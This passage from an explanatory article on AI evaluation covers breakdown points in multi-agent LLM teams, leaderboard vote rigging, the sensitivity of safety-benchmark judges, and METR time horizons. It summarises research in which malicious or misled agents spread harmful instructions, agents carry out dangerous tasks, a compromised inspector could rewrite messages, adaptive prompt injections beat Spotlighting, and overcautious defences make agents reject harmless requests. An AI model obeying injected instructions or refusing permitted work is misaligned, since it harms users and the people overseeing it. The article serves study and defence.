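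The type of task mattered about as much as the structure. The average loss was 22.6 points for code, 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. This makes the comparison between structures slightly unfair, because Self-collaboration and SPP only wrote code. The published averages appear to weight every pairing of system and task equally, so code makes up two fifths of the linear and flat averages but a quarter of the hierarchical one.

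The detailed results for GPT-3.5 with inserted errors allow a correction for this. If code gets a quarter of the weight in every group, the linear loss falls from 17.4 points to 14.4 and the flat loss from 14.1 to 9.7, while the hierarchical loss stays at 4.9. The hierarchical group still loses the least and the linear group the most, but this ranking doesn't hold for every system. On code, hierarchical AgentVerse lost 23.2 points, the same as linear MetaGPT, while MAD lost 8.5.

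Inserted errors sometimes improved a team's results, by as much as 12.1% when MAD judged chatbot answers. Huang and colleagues give two explanations. An obvious error can prompt another agent to ask for corrections, which also fix existing mistakes. It can also restart a debate when the agents keep repeating themselves. An attacker would avoid errors that helped the team, so these experiments are a better guide to accidents than to deliberate attacks.

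They also don't cover the worst position for a faulty agent. In all six systems, a different agent delivered the final result. A malicious agent in that position could replace every good answer with a bad one. The hierarchical teams' low losses therefore apply only to a faulty subordinate, and a faulty judge could do much more damage.

One of the paper's defences adds an inspector, an agent that reads every message and corrects errors. Combined with instructions for the other agents to challenge each other's work, the inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. But it can rewrite any of the team's messages, and it was assumed to be honest in the experiments. An attacker who compromised the inspector could do more harm than one who compromised the coder.

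### A strong agent that relies on a weak one

An agent can also be a team's weak point even if the attacker doesn't control it directly. Companies often save money by having a strong model coordinate the work and a cheaper one read the files. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this arrangement in two widely used coding products, Claude Code and Codex. They wrote 180 short fictional stories, each with a question that had two possible answers, and planted false records among the genuine files. The genuine record was always available, and a careful reader could tell that the false ones were suspicious.

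The table shows how many of the 180 questions the system got wrong because of the false records. The attacker controlled the same files in every column.

| Product and type of false record | Strong agent reads the files | Weak agent reads them alone | Strong agent relies on the weak one | Strong agent relies on an equally strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first type | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
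| Claude Code, second type | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, first type | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did almost no harm when the second agent was as capable as the first, so the harm came mainly from having a weaker agent read the files. In Claude Code, with the second type of false record, the strong agent noticed the suspicious features in all 180 cases when it read the files itself, but the weak agent's summary mentioned them in only 96. The strong agent still gave the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases, so it was partly at fault too.

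The paper's title overstates these results. In the second row, the team made 75 errors, compared with 136 for the weak agent alone, so the team was considerably safer than its weakest member. With another type of false record, the strong agent in Codex got 172 questions wrong without delegating. The effect therefore depends on a false record that the strong model would catch and the weak one would miss. The measurements were also noisy, since repeated tests of the same question disagreed 13% of the time.

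In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby had an attacker mislead a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator agent that gave the final answer. They tested five aggregators on 150 to 180 questions each. None made an error without the attack, but with it, the aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials.

The aggregators could hardly have done better, because the stories were fictional and the worker's report was their only evidence. When the aggregators also received the original source, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were still misled. The 751 errors therefore reflect the aggregators' limited evidence more than poor judgment. In another test using a forged document, however, four of the same five models adopted the document's claim 91% to 100% of the time.

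A single attack success rate doesn't show where in the team a failure began. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two teams that carried out the same harmful user request. In the first, the planner recognised the danger, but another agent received only a small part of the task and completed it. In the second, the planner noticed nothing, one agent refused, and the planner passed the job to another agent that complied. The first team needs to stop when its planner flags a danger, and the second needs to stop when any member refuses.

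Arora and colleagues also found that teams became less safe when the coordinator handed out only very small steps. An agent told to click a button can't tell that the click is part of a fraud. Limiting what each agent knows can protect private data, but it can also stop an honest agent from noticing an attack.

### More attackers, less measured harm

The order in which agents speak can matter more than how many are malicious. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) had a leader based on GPT-4o mini calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe with help from advisers. Supportive advisers tried to find the right answer, while misleading ones argued for a wrong formula. The leader was told that it might receive misleading advice.

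With one supportive and one misleading adviser, the leader accepted the wrong answer in 30% of trials when the misleading adviser spoke first, and in none when the supportive one did. With one supportive and two misleading advisers, the leader accepted the wrong answer in none of the trials when the supportive adviser spoke first, but in 26.7% when it spoke second. Two misleading advisers who spoke after the supportive one were therefore less harmful than one who spoke before it.

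Wiesmeier and colleagues compare this to anchoring, the human tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. The effect may be specific to weaker models, since leaders based on GPT-4o or o3-mini never accepted a single misleading adviser's answer. Each result comes from about 30 trials, so the true acceptance rate could still be up to 12%. Resisting bad advice also didn't make GPT-4o reliable, since it got the right answer only 62% of the time.

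Comparisons between one and two attackers can also mislead if the definition of success changes. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents in areas such as finance, law and healthcare, using ten language models. In three set-ups built with the AutoGen framework, attacks by one "Byzantine" agent succeeded 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the model and set-up, while attacks by two colluding agents succeeded 0% to 34% of the time. Plotting these results against the compromised fraction would make a team look safer when the attacker controls 2/4 of it instead of 1/4.

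The two attacks had different success criteria. The single Byzantine agent, which produced false or nonsensical output, succeeded if it misled the others or made the task fail. The colluding agents succeeded only if both completed a malicious action. With GPT-4o and agents taking turns in a fixed order, one Byzantine agent succeeded 48% of the time and two colluding agents 6%. But at least one of the two colluding agents completed its malicious action in 48% of the collusion tests, so most of the apparent improvement in safety came from requiring both to succeed.

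### When one compromised agent becomes several

In the tests so far, the number of compromised agents stayed fixed during each run. In a team that exchanges messages, one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others, which may then pass them on. The initial compromised fraction is the share of agents the attacker controls at the start, and the final fraction also includes agents that began following the attacker during the run. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a proposed defence for such teams, also distinguishes original attackers from agents infected later.

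In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the team had started work, the researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. In one run, that agent told a second to drop its project, the second told the manager, and the manager told the robot engineer, which ran the dangerous procedure. The fraction of faulty agents in this run rose from 1/7 to at least 4/7.

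The researchers compared four defences. Two added safety instructions, and two gave each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request. In each pair, the passive version only encouraged refusal, while the active version also encouraged agents to warn or protect the others. To check whether the defences made agents too suspicious, the researchers separately sent them unusual but harmless requests. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models from 2024.

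| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but the agents much less cooperative. With one version of GPT-4o, active instructions prevented an explosion in all 36 runs, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. The false memories avoided this trade-off on average. With one agent compromised, only the active memory would meet a standard of at least 85% on safety and 80% on cooperation. However, the attacks were 12 fixed prompts, and an adaptive attacker might find a way around the memories.

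The choice of starting agent probably made all the safety figures look better. Peigné and colleagues picked the first target at random but excluded the manager, because of its authority, and the robot engineer, because it was very likely to obey without spreading the instruction. This was reasonable for a study of how instructions spread, but it left out probably the two most dangerous positions. If every run starting from either of them had ended in an explosion, the average safety figure without a defence would have been about 55% across all seven positions, instead of 76.7% across five.

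An attack can spread between agents that don't communicate directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants with separate, private memories, whose users sent each other documents. An assistant that read a poisoned document could store the malicious text and later reproduce it in a new document, which another user's assistant then read. Each simulation started with one poisoned document. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants even when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, and some chains of infection were eight steps long.

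A test that checked only the first assistant to read the poisoned document would have missed this spread. However, the main version of the attack required the assistants to send documents to an outside service the attacker controlled, so strict limits on network access would block it.

A breakdown point should use the fraction of agents compromised at the start, because that is what the attacker has to obtain. The final fraction determines whether a guarantee still applies. By the Byzantine generals' rule, a group of ten can tolerate three traitors. If one compromised agent wins over three others, the group has four traitors and the guarantee no longer holds, although the attacker started with only 1/10 of the group.

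Few tests follow an attack long enough to measure this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covered 116 papers up to April 2026, found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions.

### The worst position, the average position and time

For teams with different roles, an evaluator can compromise each agent in turn. Let $s_i$ be the lowest safety score the attacker can cause by controlling only agent $i$. The results for the worst position and the average position are

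$$S(1) = \min_i s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar S(1) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

The first is the robustness curve's value for one compromised agent, as defined earlier. It applies when the attacker can choose which agent to compromise, while the average applies when the attacker gets a random agent.

Suppose a team has a planner, a researcher, a critic and a writer that produces the final text. The safety score is 30% if the planner is malicious, 70% if the researcher is, 80% if the critic is, and 0% if the writer is, because a malicious writer can ignore everyone else. The average is 45%. If the writer also checked the researcher's sources, the score with a malicious researcher might rise to 90%. That would raise the average to 50%, but the worst score would still be 0%, and the breakdown point would still be 1/4 for any safety threshold the team meets when no agent is malicious.

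Reporting only the score for the worst position would hide this improvement, as it would in any team where one agent fully controls the output. If a report gave only the average, readers could not tell that one agent can make every answer unsafe. Averaging also means assuming that every agent is equally easy to compromise, although one that reads web pages is usually more exposed than one that sees only messages from other agents. Publishing the score for each position avoids these problems and lets a company see which agent to protect first.

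Testing every possible placement of the faulty agents is practical when only one agent is compromised, since a team of seven has seven positions to test. The same team has 21 possible pairs and 35 possible groups of three, so an evaluator might have to test only some of the larger groups. A random sample would give a fair estimate of the average but could easily miss the worst combination. The results from Huang and colleagues suggest always including the planner in the groups tested.

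For attacks that spread, the evaluator would also have to record the score and the number of compromised agents at several points during the run. Two teams might each have two compromised agents out of ten after 20 steps, with the number no longer growing in one team but still doubling every five steps in the other. At that rate, the second team would have eight compromised agents by step 30. A single measurement at step 20 would give both teams the same result.

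## Leaderboards that a few votes can overturn

An evaluation draws its conclusion from data, some of which can be wrong or malicious, so that conclusion, such as which model ranks first, also has a breakdown point. Researchers have studied this most closely on Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena), a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. The votes record which answers people prefer, not which are safe, but researchers could measure the breakdown point of a safety ranking in the same way.

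### From votes to scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each model $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the probability that it beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

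The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only the differences between scores matter. Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, and a lead of 1.1 means odds of about 3 to 1.

A leaderboard can rank two models that were never compared directly. If A's odds of beating C are 3 to 1 and B's are 2 to 1, A's odds of beating B are 3 to 2, or a 60% chance. A vote between B and C can therefore change whether A ranks above B.

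### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change a ranking. In an old public release of Chatbot Arena data, from when versions of GPT-4 were in the lead, removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) put a different version of GPT-4 in first place.

Both votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. One prompt was about how to package Python code, and the other was about C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it strongly favoured GPT-4's in both cases, so the votes were probably careless or unusual. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which version led at first. Removing a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview was presumably second and moved up.

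Huang and colleagues call a ranking top-$k$ robust at level $\alpha$ if nobody can change which models are in the top $k$ by removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the votes or less. Changes of order within the top $k$ don't count. If $D$ is the set of $N$ votes and $K(D)$ is the resulting top $k$, the ranking's breakdown point is

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{1}{N}\,\min\{|R| : R \subset D,\; K(D \setminus R) \neq K(D)\},$$

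where $R$ is the set of removed votes. The ranking is robust at level $\alpha$ if $\varepsilon_k$ is greater than $\alpha$. On Chatbot Arena, removing three votes changed the top five, and removing just one changed the top ten.

Checking every possible set of votes is impractical, since there are 1.65 billion pairs alone. Huang and colleagues used a shortcut:

1. Calculate the scores from all the votes and identify the top $k$ models.
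2. Take one model inside the top $k$ and one outside, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate each vote's influence, meaning how much the gap between the two models would change without it.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the first model ahead, up to the permitted number.
5. Recalculate all the scores from the remaining votes.
6. If the two models have changed places, stop. Otherwise, try the next pair.

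For votes between the same two models, a vote's influence is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss has nine times as much influence as a win. This is why the method picked out two surprising defeats.

Any change that the method finds is certain, because step 5 recalculates the scores exactly. But the method can miss changes, because step 3 estimates the influence of each vote separately and votes can mask each other. For example, if two misleading votes support the same wrong result, removing either one may make little difference while removing both makes a large one. The published numbers are therefore upper bounds on the breakdown point. For Chatbot Arena the true number can hardly be much lower than two, but elsewhere the method may have missed a much smaller set.

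### Why some rankings are sturdier

The table shows how many votes or games were enough to change the leader in each dataset.

| Dataset | Who judged | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
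| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully designed questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the expert judges made its ranking harder to overturn. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly hard to overturn when a language model judged the answers. MT-bench also compared only six models, so its leader may have had no close rival.

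A wider gap between the top models makes the leader harder to change. Removing two Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change it in the full data. When the researchers first deleted every vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals, and when they deleted the models in second to fifth place, it took 63.

The order of two nearly tied models hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot, but companies advertise first place, and a bare ranking doesn't show how narrow the lead is. LMArena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their scores are too close to separate statistically. Even in that ranking, removing 29 votes (0.05%) changed which models were in first place.

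Losing data at random is much less of a problem. Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 each time, and the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The leader never changed in the other datasets.

### Dropping, adding and replacing votes

Suppose 55 people vote for A and 45 for B. Someone could put B ahead by dropping 11 of A's votes or adding 11 for B. Replacing six of A's votes with votes for B would also be enough, because each replacement reduces A's lead by two.

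Dropping, adding and replacing votes require different kinds of access. The site's operators can drop votes, for example by tightening a spam filter, while an ordinary visitor can only add them. Replacing votes requires control of existing voters or the database, though careless voters can have a similar effect. Wenting Zhao and colleagues, whose work Huang and colleagues summarise, replaced 10% of votes with random ones and found that two models moved by up to five places.

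Someone who wants to add fake votes must first work out which anonymous model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes simple programs that could recognise a chosen model more than 95% of the time from the words it used. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, 696 fake votes moved the second-placed model to first. The attacker voted only when that model appeared, so casting those votes took 45,000 conversations.

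Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, studied attacks that also use conversations in which the target model does not appear. Because all the scores are linked, an attacker can help a model by voting against its rivals when they face other models. The paper reports that a few hundred rigged votes can be enough to raise a model's rank, though larger gains took many more. With 20,000 rigged votes, about 1.2% of the total, the models tested rose by around ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target's own contests. They rose five or six places even if the target never appeared. These models started at 92nd of 129 on average, and the simulation assumed that the attacker could identify every model correctly.

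Defences can make such attacks more expensive without changing the number of votes needed. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack costs about $440 on a site with no protection. Rejecting reused prompts would add about $2.20 per conversation, or $99,000 for the 45,000 conversations in the example above. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena on further protections, including logins. The site said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings.

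Chatbot Arena's main ranking has since grown to more than 5 million votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that the number of manipulated votes needed rises roughly in proportion to the total, so the fraction is a better guide than the count when comparing a small leaderboard with a large one. The count was the better guide for poisoned training documents.

Leaderboards can also be manipulated without dishonest votes. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, adding contests with Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd to 18th, because it did relatively well in Hungarian. Another model rose from 19th to 4th after the simulation added ten copies of the model that helped it most. This works when the copied model usually loses to the attacker's model but beats the attacker's rivals. An evaluator who counted only votes as components would miss both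 attacks.

### The same check on a safety benchmark

Nobody appears to have published a worst-case check of this kind for a safety benchmark. The closest is Oh (2026), *Position*, which checks benchmarks of general ability. It defines a comparison's breakdown point as the smallest share of a benchmark's tasks whose removal would reverse which of two models has the better average, and it treats 20% or less as fragile. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, a result is therefore fragile if removing 11 subjects can reverse it. Across ten benchmarks, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed this test or one of two others, on the size and consistency of the lead.

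A simple average doesn't require the influence shortcut. Removing tasks in order of how much they favour the leader always finds the smallest set whose removal reverses the result. If removing a given number of tasks this way doesn't reverse it, removing any other set of that size won't either. Many safety benchmarks report a simple average of pass/fail verdicts, so their publishers could calculate exactly how many removals would reverse a result.

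Published results already allow a rough estimate of how many verdicts would have to change to alter which model ranks safest on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge six models' responses, with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. With one wording, MiniMax M2 ranked safest, with 2.6% of its responses judged harmful, and GPT-4.1 tied for second with 3.9%. The difference is about five responses, so changing about six of the 2,400 verdicts would put GPT-4.1 ahead. Replacing a verdict has no more effect than dropping it, because each verdict affects only one model's score, unlike a head-to-head vote.

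With another wording, the two models tied at 4.2%. With a third, MiniMax M2 scored 0% and GPT-4.1 scored 5%, a gap of about 20 verdicts. In 51.5% of random resamples, at least two wordings gave different results for which of these two models was safer, although Zhang describes MiniMax M2's position as stable.

A change to the judge can easily affect more than six verdicts. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, a difference of about 97 verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's policy flipped the verdicts on 2.9% to 7.4% of items. On 400 requests that would be 12 to 30 verdicts per model, though flips in opposite directions could partly cancel out. Judges also make many ordinary mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,442 human-verified labels for responses to attacks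 and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance.

The breakdown point again depends on what counts as a component. It is about 6/2,400 if the evaluator counts verdicts, but 1/1 if the evaluator counts judges, because one model judged every response. Human judges might not be much safer. If ten people each judged 240 responses, including at least six from GPT-4.1 that the others would have called harmful, one dishonest judge could reverse the result. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between human and model judges in how easily removing votes changed a ranking.

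Small margins are common in safety rankings too. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had seven model judges rate responses to attacks on four older models. For six of the judges, the safest model stayed the same in only 39% to 85% of random resamples, because the models' scores were so close. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared 13 models and found that the ranks of those in the middle varied most between benchmarks and scoring methods.

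The top and bottom places on a leaderboard can be harder to overturn. In Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 wordings, each time by at least about 20 verdicts.

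## Turning a measured curve into a single number

Choosing a different safety threshold can also reverse the order of two AI systems, even if the votes and verdicts stay the same. The table gives results for two invented systems, A and B, at five compromised fractions.

| Compromised fraction | Safe trials, system A (invented) | Safe trials, system B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 10% | 97% | 88% |
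| 20% | 95% | 80% |
| 30% | 40% | 72% |
| 40% | 5% | 64% |

If the evaluator requires 90%, A looks much more robust. Its score passes through 90% somewhere between the tests at 20% and 30%, and a straight line between the two results puts the breakdown point at

$$20 + 10 \times \frac{95-90}{95-40} \approx 20.9\%.$$

The same method gives 7.5% for B. With a threshold of 70%, A's breakdown point is 24.5% and B's is 32.5%, so B is now ahead. The two curves cross at a score of about 77%, and B has the higher breakdown point at any threshold below that.

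One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to weight each score by how likely that level of attack is. If the system's owner expects no compromised components in 90% of uses, 10% compromised in 8% of uses and 30% compromised in 2%, the weighted scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.90 \times 98 + 0.08 \times 97 + 0.02 \times 40 \approx 96.8$$

$$\text{B: } 0.90 \times 96 + 0.08 \times 88 + 0.02 \times 72 \approx 94.9.$$

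A wins, mainly because it does slightly better when nobody attacks, and that result accounts for about 91% of each total. But B would win if the most serious attack made up 8% of uses instead of 2%, and it wins by 80 to 67 if all five results count equally. Weighting by frequency makes sense for accidental faults, because an owner can estimate how often they happen from past records. It is less reliable for attacks, since anyone who learns that A collapses at 30% has a good reason to attack at that level.

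### Too few trials and too few fractions

These calculations treat every score as exact, but evaluators estimate scores from a limited number of trials. If a system passes all 25 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from zero to about 13%. A system that failed 13% of the time would pass all 25 trials about 3% of the time. Passing all 25 trials therefore does not show that a system meets a 90% threshold.

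A's measured rate was 95% with 20% compromised, but with 100 trials at each fraction, the true rate could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. B's measured rate was 88% with 10% compromised, and its true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 93%. Both ranges include the 90% threshold, so neither result is clearly above or below it.

Sampling error in a score shifts the breakdown point more when the curve is shallow than when it is steep. A score near 70% from 100 trials is uncertain by about nine points in either direction. B's score falls by only 0.8 points for each additional percentage point of compromised components, so a nine-point error could shift its breakdown point by about 11 percentage points. On the steep part of A's curve, the same error would shift A's breakdown point by less than two. Fitting one curve to all the results reduces the uncertainty, provided the curve has the right shape.

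A's breakdown point is uncertain mainly because nobody tested between 20% and 30%. The system might stay at 95% until 29% of its components are compromised, or collapse at 21%. The figure of 20.9% comes entirely from assuming a straight line between the two tested points. Three more tests, each halving the remaining gap, would locate the drop to within about one percentage point. But if A has only ten components, there is nothing to test between 2/10 and 3/10, and its breakdown point is 3/10 at both the 90% and 70% thresholds. B's would be 1/10 at the 90% threshold and 4/10 at the 70% threshold.

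A measured curve may also cross the threshold more than once. If B had scored 92% instead of 80% at 20% compromised, it would have dropped below 90%, recovered and dropped again. Straight-line interpolation would put the first drop at 7.5% and the second at 21%. The evaluator should report the first, because a true robustness curve never rises. This is equivalent to replacing each score with the lowest score measured up to that point on the curve.

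The drawback of this correction is that the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. A system that is safe in exactly 92% of cases at every fraction has about a 62% chance of scoring below 90% at least once in five tests of 100 trials each. An evaluator who sees a surprising dip should therefore repeat that test before reporting it as the breakdown point.

An average can also hide a very serious failure. Suppose the tests of A at 20% compromised covered 20 scenarios with five trials each. A would score 95% if it failed every trial of one scenario and passed all the others, but an attacker who could choose the scenario would always succeed. The average also counts a rude reply the same as sending the company's savings to a stranger. An evaluator could address both problems by publishing the lowest score for any scenario and setting a separate, much stricter limit for catastrophic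 outcomes. But strict limits take a lot of testing, because an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

### What attacks and proofs can establish

More trials reduce random error but don't correct for weak attacks, because a breakdown point measured with known attacks is only an upper bound. For A at the 90% threshold, that bound is 30%, the lowest fraction at which the measured score was below 90%.

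The bound can be very loose. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences it tested, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Two of the defences try to keep an agent focused on its user's request. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted material. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In an online contest with more than 500 participants, people made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

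The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all. Their results therefore don't show how much a defence increases the resources an attacker needs, and the researchers warn against using the figures to rank the defences. But the results show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of safety.

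An adaptive attack could also reverse the ranking of the two invented systems, even at the same threshold. If someone found an attack that reduced A's score to 85% with 10% of its components compromised, A's breakdown point at the 90% threshold would fall from 20.9% to 6.2%. That is below B's 7.5%, though B's might fall too if attackers put the same effort into attacking it. A comparison is fair only if both systems have faced attacks of similar strength.

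A certificate provides the lower bound. If a proof guarantees that at least 92% of A's test answers stay safe whatever an attacker does with up to 10% of the components, A's breakdown point on those questions must be above 10%. Combined with the attack results, this places the true value above 10% and no higher than 30%. Better attacks can lower the upper bound, and better proofs can raise the lower one. A wide gap does not show whether the attacks were weak or the proven bound was loose. Most systems in this field have no certificate, so their only proven lower bound is zero.

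### How toxicologists stopped rewarding small experiments

Toxicologists had a similar problem when they used animal experiments to set safe doses of chemicals. For decades they relied on the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which treated animals show no statistically significant harm compared with untreated ones. The NOAEL can only be one of the doses the experimenters chose to test. It also tends to be higher in small experiments, because real harm is less likely to reach statistical significance with fewer animals.

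If AI evaluators used this method, they would get a better figure for System B from 25 trials at each fraction than from 250. In 25 trials, B would give 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16 safe responses if the results matched its percentages exactly. The drop from 24 to 20 is not statistically significant, so B would have no observed effect at 20% compromised, even though a fifth of its responses there are unsafe. In 250 trials, the drop from 240 to 220 is significant, and the figure would be 0%.

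In 1984 Kenny Crump proposed using a benchmark dose instead of the NOAEL. Toxicologists choose a small amount of harm, often a 10% increase in risk. They fit a curve to the results for all the doses and find the dose at which the curve reaches that amount. They usually take the lower confidence limit of this estimate as the starting point for setting a safe dose. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Food Safety Authority both prefer this method to the NOAEL.

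A straight line fitted to B's results crosses the 90% threshold at 7.5%. The lower 95% confidence limit is about 5.5% with 250 trials at each fraction and close to zero with only 25, so a developer who wants a better figure has a reason to run more trials.

However, the confidence limit covers only random variation. Attackers look for more harmful methods after a test shows that a system is fairly safe, so 5.5% would be a cautious estimate for the attacks in the test but could still be too high for new ones. This is a smaller problem in toxicology, because chemicals don't adapt to test results.

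### Two time horizons for one model

The best-known single number in AI evaluation also depends on a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR runs each model six times on every task, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. One can write the curve as

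$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. The chance is 50% when $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which it reads from the same curve.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that $\beta$ is about 0.8. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

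The choice of threshold even changed the ranking of some earlier models, as it did for A and B. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 had the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

A 50% success rate can also describe very different behaviour across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs a particular task done would want to know which group it is in.

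By 2026 models had become almost too capable for the benchmark to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours) and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of those were only guesses. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

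A robustness curve has the same problem if the system never falls below the threshold during the test. At a threshold of 60%, B would still pass with 40% of its components compromised, the highest fraction tested. Extending B's straight line gives a breakdown point of 45%, but the results only support reporting it as above 40%.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the updated set included much longer tasks, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week is the 50% horizon and the curve is shaped like GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would be about one working day.

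ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Breakdown points may likewise be more reliable for tracking progress between versions of a system than as absolute limits, as long as the attacks keep pace with the defences.

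Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading the horizon alongside diagnostic plots that would reveal this. Raising a breakdown point from 10% to 20% might also be much easier than raising it from 20% to 30%, and a reader could see this only from the curve.

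The number also depends on the tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with the figures that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. The benchmark estimate for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios were 33 and 41. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks, which have answers that software can check. A breakdown point measured with made-up emails and documents might also differ a lot from the one for a company's real files.

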